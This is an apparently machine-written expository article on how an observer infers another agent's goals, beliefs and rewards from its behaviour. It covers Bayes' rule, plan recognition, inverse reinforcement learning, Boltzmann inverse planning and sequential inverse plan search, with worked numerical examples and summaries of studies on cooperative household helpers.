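# Inferring another agent's intentions from its behaviour, and using the result to cooperate

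## What it means to learn from another agent's behaviour

Inferring another agent's intentions from its behaviour means working out what the agent is trying to achieve by watching what it does. In artificial intelligence and game theory, an agent is broadly anything that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a person, an animal, a household robot or a piece of software. People often make these inferences in daily life. Someone who sees a neighbour carrying boxes out to a van concludes that the neighbour is moving house, and may offer to help. Psychologists use the term theory of mind for the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and intentions to others and use them to predict what others will do. AI researchers have tried to give machines a similar ability, largely so that machines can help people or work alongside one another.

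Online Watch-And-Help, a test from *NOPA* (2023), is a typical setting. Two agents share a simulated apartment. The main agent has to set the table, load the dishwasher, stock the fridge, prepare a meal or get snacks, and the other agent, the helper, isn't told which. The helper might see the main agent take a plate from a cupboard and walk towards the table. It then has to work out the goal and start fetching the remaining things. The score is the gain in speed. If the main agent alone needs 100 steps and the pair needs 80, the gain is 100/80 − 1, or 25 per cent.

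*Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems for Problem Solving* (2025) describes an older version that gave the helper an easier start. The helper, Bob, first watched Alice do her whole task once, then joined her in an unfamiliar home to help her reach the same goal. In the online version, the helper has to infer the goal during the work and revise its guess as it sees more. *MindZero* (2026) still used the online version, with different apartments for training and testing.

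The demonstrator is the agent whose behaviour provides the evidence, whether or not it intends to show anything. The observer is the agent that watches that behaviour and draws inferences from it.

### How this differs from learning from demonstration

Learning from demonstration is an established machine learning method for using the behaviour of others. *A Survey of Robot Learning from Demonstration* (Argall, Chernova and colleagues, 2009) defines it as a technique that develops policies, meaning rules for what to do in each situation, from examples that pair situations with actions. A person might steer a robot arm through a task several times, after which the robot reproduces the movement. Copying is a sensible strategy here because the person is a teacher and wants the robot to do what they demonstrate.

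Copying stops being sensible when the demonstrator has aims of its own. Filos, Lyle and colleagues (2021), in *PsiPhi-Learning*, study a learner that has recordings of other agents but knows neither their goals nor their skill, and those agents have "no incentive to educate" it. Their example is a self-driving car surrounded by drivers who may all be competent but are going to different places, so copying the car in front would take it to the wrong destination. Filos and colleagues therefore separate the features of the environment that matter to every agent from each agent's preferences. They report that their learner learns faster when a demonstrator's goals overlap even partly with its own, and falls back on ordinary trial and error when they do not. Copying can fail even when the goals agree. *Social Learning through Interactions with Other Agents* (2024), a survey, describes agents that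 performed well while they had an expert to follow but failed to generalise once the expert was gone.

The demonstrator may also have different abilities from the learner. In *Smart Help* (2024), the simulated person receives a new task and a new set of capabilities in each round, to represent people with various disabilities, and the helper has to infer both. The two are easy to confuse, because a person who leaves the top shelf alone may not want anything on it or may be unable to reach it. A useful helper would behave differently in each case. When the demonstrator and learner also have different bodies, even plain imitation requires translating one body's movements into the other's. Roboticists call this the correspondence problem, which *DIRIGENt* (2025) describes as the challenge of mapping a human body onto a robotic one.

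Differences in knowledge cause similar trouble. In one scene from *MindPower* (2025), a set of tests for household agents, the power fails while a person is reading, and the person gets up and walks around. The home has no flashlight, so the person is probably looking for candles. If they go to the wrong drawer, an observer should conclude that they believe the candles are there, not that they want whatever the drawer holds. *MindPower* has 200 examples of hidden goals and 390 that depend on correcting a false belief.

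An agent may behave differently when it knows it is being watched. A teacher chooses which examples to show and often explains them, so the learner can get information from the choice of examples as well as the actions. The 2024 survey cites a comparison by Ramrakhya and colleagues in which training on 70,000 human demonstrations gave better results than training on 240,000 recordings of artificial agents. This suggests that the quality of demonstrations matters a good deal, although people and artificial agents differ in many ways besides any wish to teach. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) distinguish research in which the demonstrator is unaware of the learner or indifferent to it from research in which the demonstrator is inclined to help. They add that demonstrators whose interests conflict with the observer's may have reason to misrepresent what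 they want.

Researchers do not always use terms that reflect these differences. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring what an agent values from what it does. Dafoe and colleagues describe it as learning from an agent that takes no notice of the learner, whereas *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (2022) describes it as learning from examples that a teacher provides. An observer that wrongly assumes it is being taught will infer too much from the demonstrator's choices.

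### Terms, and Bayes' rule

A *state* describes the parts of the world that matter to the task at one moment, such as where the plates are, where the person is standing, and whether the fridge is open. An *action* is something an agent can do in a state. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. If someone nearly always closes the fridge after using it, their policy gives closing it a high probability in the state "fridge open, hands free".

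A *reward function* gives each state or action a number for how much the agent values it. The standard assumption is that an agent tries to maximise its total reward over time, with later rewards counting for somewhat less:

R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

Here s and a are the state and action at each step, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1.

A *goal* is a state of the world that an agent acts to bring about. *NOPA* writes each goal as a list of conditions with counts, like "three plates on the table". A reward function can express a goal by giving a high number to states where the conditions hold, but it can also express things the goal leaves out, such as how much the agent minds breaking a plate on the way. An agent has an *intention* when it has committed to a goal and a plan for reaching it. A driver may have the goal of reaching the exit lane and only some miles later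 form the intention to cut across behind a particular lorry. A *belief* is something an agent takes to be true of the world, often with some probability, and it can be wrong.

Bayes' rule is the arithmetic for revising a belief in the light of evidence. The observer starts with a *prior*, the probability it gives each candidate goal before seeing anything. For each goal it then asks how probable the observed action would be if that were the demonstrator's goal. This is the *likelihood*. The *posterior* is the revised probability:

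P(goal | action) = P(action | goal) × P(goal) / P(action)

The vertical bar means "given". The denominator is the sum of the numerators over all candidate goals, so the posteriors add up to one.

Suppose that a helper considers three goals and sees the demonstrator take a plate from the cupboard, and then another. With numbers invented for illustration:

| Goal | Prior | Likelihood of first plate | Posterior | Likelihood of second plate | New posterior |
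|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare a meal | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.29 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| Set the table | 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.53 | 0.7 | 0.89 |
| Get snacks | 0.20 | 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.1 | 0.04 |

For the first plate, the products of prior and likelihood are 0.10, 0.18 and 0.06, which sum to 0.34. Dividing each product by that sum gives the first posterior, which becomes the prior for the second plate. After two plates, the helper has gone from mildly favouring "prepare a meal" to being nearly confident in "set the table".

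To fill in the likelihood columns, the observer needs to predict how this demonstrator would behave under each goal, which amounts to having a policy for each. The rule also compares only the goals on the list. If the person is packing the plates because they are moving house, and that goal is not on the list, the posteriors still add up to one, and the observer grows more certain of a wrong answer with each plate.

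### Why cooperation needs the inference

Dafoe and colleagues use a small game to show what an observer loses by not knowing what another agent wants. Two researchers, Row and Column, each choose to work on problem C or problem D. Column prefers C and would like to work on it with Row. Row is content with either problem as long as they work together. Each cell of the table lists Row's payoff first.

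| | Column chooses C | Column chooses D |
|---|---|---|
| **Row chooses C** | 1, 1 | −0.1, 0 |
| **Row chooses D** | 0, 0.5 | 1, 0 |

Column does better by choosing C whatever Row does. If Row chooses C, Column gets 1 for choosing C and 0 otherwise; if Row chooses D, Column gets 0.5 for choosing C and 0 otherwise. If Row knows these payoffs, it can predict that Column will choose C and choose C too, which gives both players the best available outcome. This is called a one-sided assurance game because only Row needs assurance about the other player.

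A Row who does not know Column's payoffs has to estimate the probability p that Column will choose C. Row's average payoff is p − 0.1(1 − p) from choosing C and 1 − p from choosing D, so C is better only when p exceeds 1.1/2.1, or about 0.52. Below that threshold Row chooses D and Column chooses C, so Row gets 0 and Column gets 0.5, when each would have got 1 if Row had chosen C. Both prefer that outcome, and they miss it only because Row does not know Column's payoffs.

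Observation can fix this. Suppose Row starts with a probability of 0.4 that Column prefers C, and assumes that Column will work on whichever problem it prefers. Row should choose D, which is worth 0.6 on average against 0.34 for C. Row then notices that Column has spent the week reading about C, and judges this three times as likely from a researcher who prefers C as from one who prefers D. By Bayes' rule, the probability that Column prefers C rises to 1.2/1.8, or about 0.67. C is now worth 0.63 and D only 0.33, so Row switches. Row would have switched on any evidence more than 1.65 times as likely if Column prefers C as if it prefers D, so the evidence did not have to be conclusive.

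This example is an easy case because Column's preferences determine what Column will do. In the Stag Hunt, another game that Dafoe and colleagues discuss, two hunters get 1 each if both go for the stag, a hunter who goes for it alone gets −1.2, and a hunter who goes for hare gets 0 whatever the other does. Each may know the other's payoffs exactly and still hesitate, because the stag is worth hunting only if the other hunter will join in with a probability above about 0.55. That probability depends on what the other hunter expects the first to do. So an agent needs to know more than what its partner wants, and Dafoe and colleagues look to communication for the rest.

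### Behaviour, preferences and beliefs about beliefs

Dafoe and colleagues say an agent has *understanding* when it takes adequate account of the consequences of its actions, of how another agent will behave, or of what lies behind that behaviour, such as beliefs and preferences. The definition does not require deliberate reasoning. It includes a sports team whose members have trained together until they anticipate each other's movements, and an animal whose responses have evolved to suit those of its rivals.

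Dafoe and colleagues distinguish between understanding another agent's behaviour, its preferences and its recursive beliefs. Understanding its behaviour means knowing its strategy, which is what it would do in response to each thing that might happen. In principle, this is all that cooperation requires, because two agents who know each other's strategies can tell whether a cooperative arrangement will last. In repeated games where each side can cooperate or defect, the tit-for-tat strategy cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. One of its merits, according to Dafoe and colleagues, is that other players can easily work out what it does.

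Even so, they consider it generally implausible that an observer could learn enough about a strategy from behaviour alone. Most games allow far too many strategies to compute. A strategy is also unobservable, because the observer cannot see what the agent would have done in other circumstances. For example, a tit-for-tat player and a player who cooperates unconditionally will behave identically until their partner defects. An agent may also have an incentive to misrepresent its strategy. They therefore advise looking instead at the causes of behaviour, namely the other agent's private information, preferences and beliefs. A single preference can account for many actions, including actions in situations that have not yet come up. In *MindPower*, a person puts a cutting board on the table and a carrot on the board, and then starts searching. If the person's goal is to cut the carrot, they probably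 need a knife, although none of their actions so far has involved one.

Recent evidence suggests that asking an agent to predict its partner's behaviour can make cooperation worse. Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026), in *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, had pairs of agents controlled by large language models share household tasks in a simulator, 1,000 in all. With all four models tested, agents wasted less effort when they could see what their partner was doing. When the prompt also told the agent to predict its partner's next action before choosing its own, the success rate fell in 15 of 16 combinations of model and available information. Prediction may not account for the whole drop, because the same prompt also listed the partner's possible actions and some of the models were small. The prompt asked only for the next action, so the study doesn't show whether a good inference about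 the partner's goal would have helped.

Preferences are also difficult to infer. Dafoe and colleagues note that people may not be conscious of their own preferences, and that an observer often needs considerable prior knowledge to learn anything useful about them from behaviour. Recursive beliefs, meaning beliefs about another agent's beliefs, which may in turn be about one's own, add a further difficulty. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) point out in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* that it is unclear how to predict an opponent who is also predicting you.

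An observer that wants to cooperate has to choose what to infer and then compute it from the actions it sees. It has to allow for demonstrators that make mistakes, respond to other agents or know they are being watched. If the demonstrator is also reasoning about the observer, the observer may have to simulate that reasoning. Finally, the observer has to decide how to act on a conclusion that could be wrong.

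## Deciding what to infer: actions, goals, rewards or beliefs

The designer of an observer has to decide what the observer should learn from a demonstration. This table lists the options roughly from the least inference to the most.

| What the observer infers | What it can then do | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The actions (copying) | Repeat them in the same situation | A body and starting point like the demonstrator's |
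| The effect (emulation) | Reach the same end state in its own way | A demonstration that succeeded, and knowledge of what its own actions do |
| A goal from a list (goal recognition) | Predict the rest of an unfinished task, or help with it | The list, and a model of how the demonstrator would pursue each goal |
| A reward function (inverse reinforcement learning) | Weigh side effects and trade-offs, including in new situations | More varied behaviour, and an assumption about how the demonstrator plans |
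| A goal and beliefs together | Make sense of actions that rest on a mistake | A model of what the demonstrator might believe, and more computation |

### Copying actions, effects and intentions

Suppose a robot watches a person walk from the kitchen door to the fridge, three squares east and one square north. The robot is two squares east of the fridge, so if it repeats the person's moves, it ends up five squares east and one square north of the fridge. Learning a policy from the demonstration does not help either, because the person never stood on the robot's square and so never showed what to do there. If the robot infers that the person wanted to be at the fridge, it can plan its own route, two squares west. The same inference would work if the robot had wheels and had to go around a step that the person walked over.

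Emulation would also have worked here, because the robot could see the person reach the fridge, but it fails when the demonstrator doesn't achieve the goal. *Towards Computational Models of Intention Detection and Intention Prediction* (Bonchek-Dokow and Kaminka, 2013) describes an experiment by the psychologist Andrew Meltzoff with 18-month-old children. Some of them watched an adult try and fail three times to pull apart a two-piece toy dumbbell. When given the toy, these children pulled it apart about as often as children who had seen the adult succeed. Most children who had seen the adult handle it in some other way, or not at all, did not pull it apart. A child who only reproduced end states would have left the dumbbell in one piece after watching the failed attempts.

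Psychologists call blind copying *mimicry*, and use *imitation* for copying the parts of the behaviour that seem intended. Lopes, Melo and colleagues (2009), in *A computational model of social-learning mechanisms*, put imitation and emulation into one formula. Their simulated observer gives each action three scores. Q_B is its own preference, which favours saving energy. Q_E measures how well the action reproduces the final state of the demonstration, and Q_I how well it serves the demonstrator's most likely goal. The observer takes the action with the highest weighted sum:

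Q = λ_B Q_B + λ_E Q_E + λ_I Q_I, where the weights λ add up to 1

Suppose actions A and B both turn on a lamp, and the demonstrator uses A. Q_E is 1 for both actions because both reproduce the effect. Q_I is 1 for A and 0 for B because the demonstrator could have used B and didn't. That choice makes "turn on the lamp using A" more likely to be the goal than "turn on the lamp". A goal in this model can therefore include how the agent acts.

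This accounts for a well-known result with infants, who watched an adult switch on a light by touching a panel with her forehead. Of the infants, 69 per cent used their own foreheads when the adult's hands had been free, compared with 21 per cent when she had been holding a blanket around herself. In the model, an adult with free hands could have chosen an easier action, so the use of the head counts as part of her goal. When her hands are occupied, the goals "touch the panel" and "touch the panel with the head" explain her behaviour equally well, so the simulated observer picks one at random and copies the head movement less often.

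Lopes and colleagues also simulated an experiment in which a demonstrator pushed a stick into the top of a box, which did nothing, and then into the front, which released a reward. Children of three and four copied both steps even when the box was transparent and they could see that the first did nothing. Chimpanzees largely dropped the useless step once they could see inside. The model reproduces both patterns if children are given a higher λ_I than chimpanzees. The researchers set the weights themselves, so the simulation shows that one mechanism could produce both patterns, but it doesn't explain why children would give more weight to the demonstrator's intention.

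### From plan libraries to planners

Goal recognition means choosing, from a list of candidate goals, the one that best explains a partly observed sequence of actions. Early systems did this with a plan library, a stored collection of the ways to achieve each goal. *Generalized Plan Recognition* (Kautz and Allen, 1986) used a library of plans for making pasta. Kautz gave the first formal description of the task in his thesis, which assumed that the library was complete and preferred explanations that left the fewest observations unrelated to one another. *Assimilation in Plan Recognition via Truth Maintenance with Reduced Redundancy*, a 1990 thesis, observed that most systems relied on a complete set of stored plans and failed when an agent followed a new one. Bonchek-Dokow and Kaminka add that a library cannot account for failed attempts like the one with the dumbbell.

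Ramírez and Geffner (2009), in *Plan Recognition as Planning*, replaced the library with a planner, a program that works out a sequence of actions for reaching a goal. They define a recognition problem by three things:

- a planning domain, which consists of the facts that can be true or false, the initial state, and the available actions with their preconditions, effects and costs;
- a set of possible goals, each of which is a set of facts to make true;
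- a sequence of observed actions, which may have gaps.

The solution is the set of goals that have an optimal plan containing the observed actions in the right order. To test a goal, the planner finds the lowest cost of reaching it, and then the lowest cost of reaching it with a plan that includes the observed actions in that order. If the two costs are equal, the goal is part of the solution.

In one example, an agent is rearranging six lettered blocks to spell "year", "yeast" or "tray". The observer sees it lift T off A, lift R off E, and later pick T up from the table. Each word takes at least 14 actions from the starting arrangement. Only "tray" has a 14-action plan that includes all three observed actions, so the observer infers that goal without needing a stored plan for it.

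The newer approach can also handle the older one's plan libraries. *Heuristics for Planning, Plan Recognition and Parsing* (2016) shows how to translate a plan library into a planning problem that a planner can search. To use a planner, though, the observer has to know what every action does and solve planning problems for each candidate goal.

The 2009 method also assumes a perfectly efficient demonstrator. Ramírez and Geffner's *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010) describes an agent that crosses a grid with six possible destinations and reaches one by a slightly roundabout path. The 2009 method rules out all six, including the one the agent reaches. The 2010 method instead gives each destination a probability, based on how efficiently the agent could reach it while complying with the observations.

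Knowing the goal is not enough to predict what the demonstrator will do next, because a plan may leave the order of its steps open. The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) notes that action predictions based on a recognised plan are often less precise than those from a model of the agent's policy. However, a model of the policy does not show what the actions are for.

### When the true goal is not on the list

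A *closed* list of candidates is one the observer takes to be complete. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) still defines goal recognition this way, as ranking a finite set of goals that contains the true one. With an *open* list, the demonstrator may want something the designer did not think of.

A method that only rules goals out can eliminate every goal. The observer then knows that something is wrong, although the cause might be a careless demonstrator rather than a missing goal. A method that produces probabilities gives no such warning, as the example of the person packing plates showed. Suppose two goals are initially equally likely, and the observed actions have a probability of 0.01 under the first and 0.001 under the second. The observer will be 91 per cent sure of the first, even though it explains the behaviour very poorly.

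Anschel and Keren (2026), in *WoRD*, tested what happens when the true goal is missing from the list of candidates. In a simulated room with two destinations, they replaced the agent's real destination with two places well off its path, so every candidate was wrong. OWR, an older method that runs a separate tracking filter for each destination, was at least 90 per cent confident in a wrong answer in all 200 trials. Their method, WoRD, learns from recorded movements how agents travel to each destination, and it was that confident in only 3 per cent of trials. However, WoRD's average confidence in its top candidate was still 0.80, so a helper that acted whenever confidence reached 0.75 would often have acted on a wrong goal.

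One remedy is to add a candidate for "something else". In the example with two goals, suppose the observer gives it a prior of 0.1, splits the rest equally between the listed goals, and assumes that the observed actions have a probability of 0.2 under "something else". The posterior for "something else" is then 0.80, and the first goal drops to 0.18. The observer can now tell that it probably doesn't understand the demonstrator, so it has good reason to wait or ask. However, someone has to make up the 0.2, since an unspecified goal does not predict any particular behaviour.

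Making the list longer can also reduce accuracy and increase training time. When Anschel and Keren added six irrelevant destinations to the original two, WoRD's accuracy fell from 93 to 75 per cent. *GRAIL* (2026) trains a separate policy for each goal, so its training time grows in proportion to the number of goals. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) handles very large or infinite sets of goals by generating candidates from what the observer sees and weighing them by Bayesian inference. This avoids listing every goal in advance, but the observer can still miss the true goal if it never generates it.

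### Why behaviour does not determine a reward function

Inverse reinforcement learning does not need a list of named goals, but many reward functions can fit the same behaviour. This ambiguity remains even if the observer knows everything except the reward, including the demonstrator's optimal policy, as these algorithms conventionally assume (Ortmann, Dutt and Luhmann, 2024, *Social Learning via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*).

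The simplest reward function gives zero to every action. Every action is then optimal, so this function is consistent with any behaviour. It is a trivial solution, and according to Ortmann and colleagues, early work by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell concentrated on estimating the reward while avoiding such solutions.

Potential-based shaping produces alternatives that are harder to spot. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, with zero for the end of the task, and change the reward as follows:

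R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the state that the action leads to. The agent loses on leaving a state whatever it gained on entering it. Over a whole route, the additions cancel except for −Φ of the starting state. That term is the same for every route, so the best route stays the best.

A person is in a corridor with two doors. The left door leads to a study, where they can read, and the right door leads to a kitchen, where they can eat. Either activity ends the task. Let γ be 0.9, and let Φ be 20 for the kitchen and zero everywhere else.

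| | Left door | Read | Total via left | Right door | Eat | Total via right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 0 | 4 | 3.6 | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| Shaped reward | 0 | 4 | 3.6 | 18 | −10 | 9 |

The first row describes someone who wants a meal, and the second describes someone who loves the right-hand door and tolerates the meal that follows. Both always go right, so watching them in this corridor for longer would not help tell them apart.

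If the observer only wants to predict what the person will do in this corridor, the ambiguity between these two rewards is harmless. The all-zero reward is less useful because it is consistent with every choice, so it can't be used to predict which one the person will make. An observer that assumes Boltzmann rationality, under which better actions are more likely but not certain, can reject the all-zero reward after seeing the person go right many times. It cannot reject the shaped reward, because shaping leaves the differences in value between the available actions unchanged.

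The ambiguity matters when the layout changes. Suppose the kitchen is now behind the left door and the study behind the right. Under the original reward, left is worth 9 and right 3.6. Under the shaped reward, left is worth −9 and right 21.6, so an observer using it would direct a hungry person to the study. The observer would have avoided this mistake if it had attached the 18 to entering the kitchen instead of to using the right-hand door, but in the old layout those were the same event. Seeing the person choose a door in the new layout would distinguish the two possibilities. Even in the original corridor, a helper using the shaped reward might try to keep the person from eating, because that reward gives eating a negative value.

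All of this assumes that the observer knows how the demonstrator plans. If it doesn't, even more reward functions fit.

### Inferring beliefs along with goals

A person's false beliefs can mislead an observer about where that person is going. Persiani and Hellström, in *Inference of the Intentions of Unknown Agents in a Theory of Mind Setting*, imagine an AI system that manages a building and sees a person walk towards a locked door without first fetching the key. If the system assumes that the person knows the door is locked, the room behind it looks like an unlikely destination. If the system allows that the person may think the door is unlocked, the room becomes a likely destination, and the system could usefully tell the person that the door is locked.

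Persiani and Hellström look for combinations of beliefs and goals that make the observed actions efficient. A combination scores 1 if the actions lie on a shortest plan, and the score shrinks exponentially with each wasted step, so two wasted steps reduce it to about 0.14. The difficulty is the number of combinations, since ten facts that the person might believe or disbelieve and five possible goals already give 5,120. So they sample combinations and concentrate on those that score well.

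Keeping the demonstrator's beliefs separate from its own also protects the observer from being misled by the demonstrator's choices. Ortmann and colleagues simulated a demonstrator that alternated between two options, one with a constant reward of 10 and the other with a constant reward of −10. Their observer, which could see the rewards, learned the value of both options correctly and remained unsure what the demonstrator believed. An observer that treated each choice as evidence of value would have rated the two options about equally.

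### Predicting, serving and adopting a goal

What an observer needs to infer depends partly on what it will do with the answer. A driver who sees a pedestrian step towards the kerb needs to predict where they are going, but does not have to help them get there. A goalkeeper predicts where a striker is aiming to block the shot. The household helper in the previous section *serves* the main agent's goal. It fetches plates because that agent wants the table set, and should stop if the agent changes its mind. An observer that *adopts* a goal will go on pursuing it after the demonstrator has lost interest or left.

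In the model of Lopes and colleagues, inferring a goal is separate from adopting it, so the observer can work out the demonstrator's goal and still ignore it if λ_I is zero. The model has no separate term for serving the goal, though the difference between serving and adopting can be important. Suppose someone reaches for the last biscuit. An observer that serves the goal passes them the biscuit, while one that adopts the goal of eating it becomes a rival. To serve the goal, the observer has to record whose it is, as in "this person has the biscuit" rather than "I have the biscuit".

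## Computing a goal from observed actions

The plate example used invented likelihoods, such as a probability of 0.6 that a person setting the table would reach for a plate. Inverse planning calculates the likelihoods instead. For each goal on its list, the observer works out how probable the observed actions would be if the demonstrator were planning sensibly towards that goal. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005) proposed this in *Bayesian models of human action understanding* as an account of how people understand one another, and later tested it against people's judgements.

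### The calculation, step by step

The observer lists the candidate goals and gives each a prior. It then repeats these steps for every action it sees:

1. For each goal g, compute the value Q of every action open to the demonstrator in its current state s. Q is the total reward the demonstrator would get by taking that action and then heading for g as efficiently as possible.
2. Turn the values into probabilities, so that better actions are more likely.
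3. Use the probability of the action the demonstrator actually took as the likelihood in Bayes' rule, and update each goal's probability as in the plate example.

For step 2, observers commonly use the Boltzmann formula:

P(a | s, g) = exp(βQ_g(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ_g(s, a′))

The sum runs over every action a′ available in s. The number β measures how reliably the demonstrator picks good actions. At β = 0 it picks at random, and at a very large β it almost always picks the best action. An action whose value is 1 lower than another's is exp(β) times less likely to be picked, or about 2.7 times when β is 1. An observer that assumes the wrong β will infer too much or too little from the actions it sees.

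A demonstrator at (0, 0) on a grid can step north, east or south. It may be heading for A at (2, 2), B at (2, −2) or C at (4, 0), each four steps away. Each step has a reward of −1, β is 1, and the goals start out equally likely.

Under goal A, each step counts as −1. A step north or east leaves three more steps, so its Q is −4. A step south leads away from A and leaves five more, so its Q is −6. Since exp(−4) is 0.0183 and exp(−6) is 0.0025, the three exponentials sum to 0.0391, and north has a probability of 0.0183/0.0391, or 0.47. The rest of the table, which gives Q first and then the probability, follows from the same arithmetic.

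| Goal | North | East | South |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −4, 0.47 | −4, 0.47 | −6, 0.06 |
| B | −6, 0.06 | −4, 0.47 | −4, 0.47 |
| C | −6, 0.11 | −4, 0.79 | −6, 0.11 |

If the demonstrator steps north, the likelihoods are 0.47 for A, 0.06 for B and 0.11 for C. The equal priors cancel out, so dividing each likelihood by their sum, 0.64, gives posteriors of 0.73 for A, 0.10 for B and 0.17 for C.

Suppose the demonstrator steps north again. The observer has to recompute the values, because the demonstrator is now at (0, 1). The probability of north is still 0.47 under A and 0.06 under B. Under C it drops from 0.11 to 0.06, because east and south now both lie on a shortest route to C and share most of the probability. Multiplying these probabilities by the latest posteriors and dividing by the sum gives new posteriors of 0.95 for A, 0.02 for B and 0.03 for C.

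If the demonstrator's first step is east instead, the posteriors are 0.27 for A, 0.27 for B and 0.46 for C. C is the most probable, even though the step brings the demonstrator equally close to all three goals, because a demonstrator heading for C has only one good first step, whereas one heading for A or B has two and takes east only about half the time. A demonstrator that wanted an observer to recognise A would therefore go north first, but the calculation assumes it has no such wish.

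Scoring whole routes instead of single steps gives a different answer. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) does this in its version of Ramírez and Geffner's probabilistic method. Each goal gets a weight of exp(−β × wasted steps), where wasted steps are the extra length of the best route that includes the observed actions. A first step north wastes two steps on the way to B or C and none on the way to A, so A gets a probability of 0.79 and the others 0.11 each. A first step east wastes nothing under any goal, so all three stay at one third. This method doesn't account for how many other good steps the demonstrator could have taken.

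### Inferring beliefs along with goals

So far the observer has assumed that the demonstrator knows the layout of the grid. Suppose instead that the demonstrator may wrongly believe that a wall runs along the east side of its column and that the only way around is two squares to the north. The observer gives this belief a prior of 0.1, whatever the goal. It now has six hypotheses, one for each pairing of a goal with a belief, and computes Q for each using the map the demonstrator believes in under that hypothesis.

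On the map with the wall, the demonstrator has to go north first for every goal, so each step north has a probability of 0.88, and two in a row have a probability of 0.78. On the true map, two steps north have a probability of 0.22 under A and less than 0.01 under B or C. After seeing both steps, the observer raises its probability that the demonstrator believes in the wall from 0.1 to 0.53. This small initial doubt about the demonstrator's beliefs makes the observer much less certain of the goal. It gave A a probability of 0.95 when it assumed that the demonstrator knew the true map, and it now gives A 0.63, B 0.18 and C 0.19.

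The demonstrator in this example never looks to see whether the wall is there. A more realistic model has to include what the demonstrator can see and how that changes its beliefs. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) models the joint inference of beliefs and desires. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) also models the inference of what the agent has seen.

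In their main example, a student leaves his office to find lunch. He knows that Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks sometimes come to campus, which has two parking spots for them. He can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far one. He walks past the Korean truck and round the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean truck. People who watch this conclude that he wanted Mexican food most and thought the Mexican truck was probably in the far spot, although no Mexican truck appears in the scene.

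For a single action, the model's calculation is as follows, where ∝ means "is proportional to":

P(beliefs, desires, percept, situation | action) ∝ P(action | new beliefs, desires) × P(new beliefs | percept, old beliefs) × P(percept | situation) × P(old beliefs, desires, situation)

The first factor is the Boltzmann formula, applied to the student's updated beliefs instead of the true state of the world. The second updates those beliefs by Bayes' rule, using what he saw. The third covers what he can see from where he stands, which the model assumes is everything in his line of sight, and the last is the prior. When the student walks past the Korean truck, he shows that he hopes for something better. He then turns back from the Lebanese truck, so he can't have been hoping for that one, which leaves the Mexican truck.

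As with Persiani and Hellström's method, the number of hypotheses grows quickly. Suppose an observer rates how much the student likes each of the three trucks on seven levels, which makes 343 combinations. The far spot may hold the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck or nothing. If the student's confidence in each comes in steps of 25 per cent, there are 15 possible beliefs, and so 5,145 hypotheses in total. The observer has to compute a separate plan for each hypothesis, allowing for what the student might see on the way and how he would respond. Such planning is intractable in general, although approximate methods work for small problems like this one.

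Baker and colleagues computed the whole joint set of hypotheses about the student's beliefs and desires in their 2017 study, but they note that this could become intractable in more complex settings. They suggest that an observer could instead alternate between inferring beliefs and inferring desires. The observer might start with no opinion about what the student believed, infer his desires from the full path, and then use those desires to infer his initial beliefs.

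### Making the computation affordable

The grid example needs only a few values of Q, but larger problems need far more. One standard method, value iteration, keeps revising the values of states until they settle. An observer using it normally has to do this for every goal before seeing any actions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues avoid most of this work with sequential inverse plan search (SIPS). They assume that the demonstrator, like the observer, doesn't plan its whole route in advance.

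Their model demonstrator searches ahead for a while, then follows a partial plan towards the most promising state it has found. It plans again when that plan runs out or something unexpected happens. The length of each search is random and averages 38 states in their main tests. The demonstrator also chooses which states to explore somewhat randomly, favouring those that look close to the goal. It carries out its plans faithfully, so its errors come from the planning.

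The observer keeps a population of guesses, each made up of a goal and a partial plan for reaching it. When a new observation arrives, the observer runs a short search to extend the plan in each guess, but only if that plan has run out. It then adjusts the weight of each guess according to how well its plan predicted what the demonstrator did. The probability of a goal is the share of the total weight held by guesses with that goal. Statisticians call this technique sequential Monte Carlo.

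Suppose an observer on the three-goal grid has ten guessed plans for each goal, and the demonstrator steps north. If six of the plans for A predicted that step, along with one for B and one for C, the other plans lose nearly all their weight and the probability of A is about 6/8, or 0.75. When a few plans hold most of the weight, the observer drops the weak ones and copies the strong ones. This saves computation but can eliminate the true goal early. An optional step called rejuvenation can restore a goal if the demonstrator later approaches it, and can revise a plan from the point where it stopped matching the observations.

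Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared SIPS with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which used value iteration and the Boltzmann formula, on four problems:

- a taxi that has to take a passenger from one place to another;
- a maze with keys, locked doors and three gems, one of which the demonstrator wants;
- lettered blocks that spell one of five words;
- an attacker on a computer network with 20 possible aims.

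The accuracy figures show how often each method ranked the true goal first after seeing three quarters of the demonstrator's actions.

| Problem | Possible states | SIPS accuracy | Value iteration accuracy | States SIPS visited | States value iteration visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 125 | 67% | 92% | 1,429 | 10,000 |
| Keys and gems | about 10⁵ | 74% | 33% | 2,099 | 250,000 |
| Block words | about 10⁵ | 91% | 56% | 2,506 | 250,000 |
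| Network attack | about 10³⁰ | 87% | 5% | 13,321 | 250,000 |

In the maze, SIPS took an average of 0.86 seconds per step and value iteration took 154. The researchers ran the two methods on different computers and in different programming languages, so the number of states visited is a fairer comparison.

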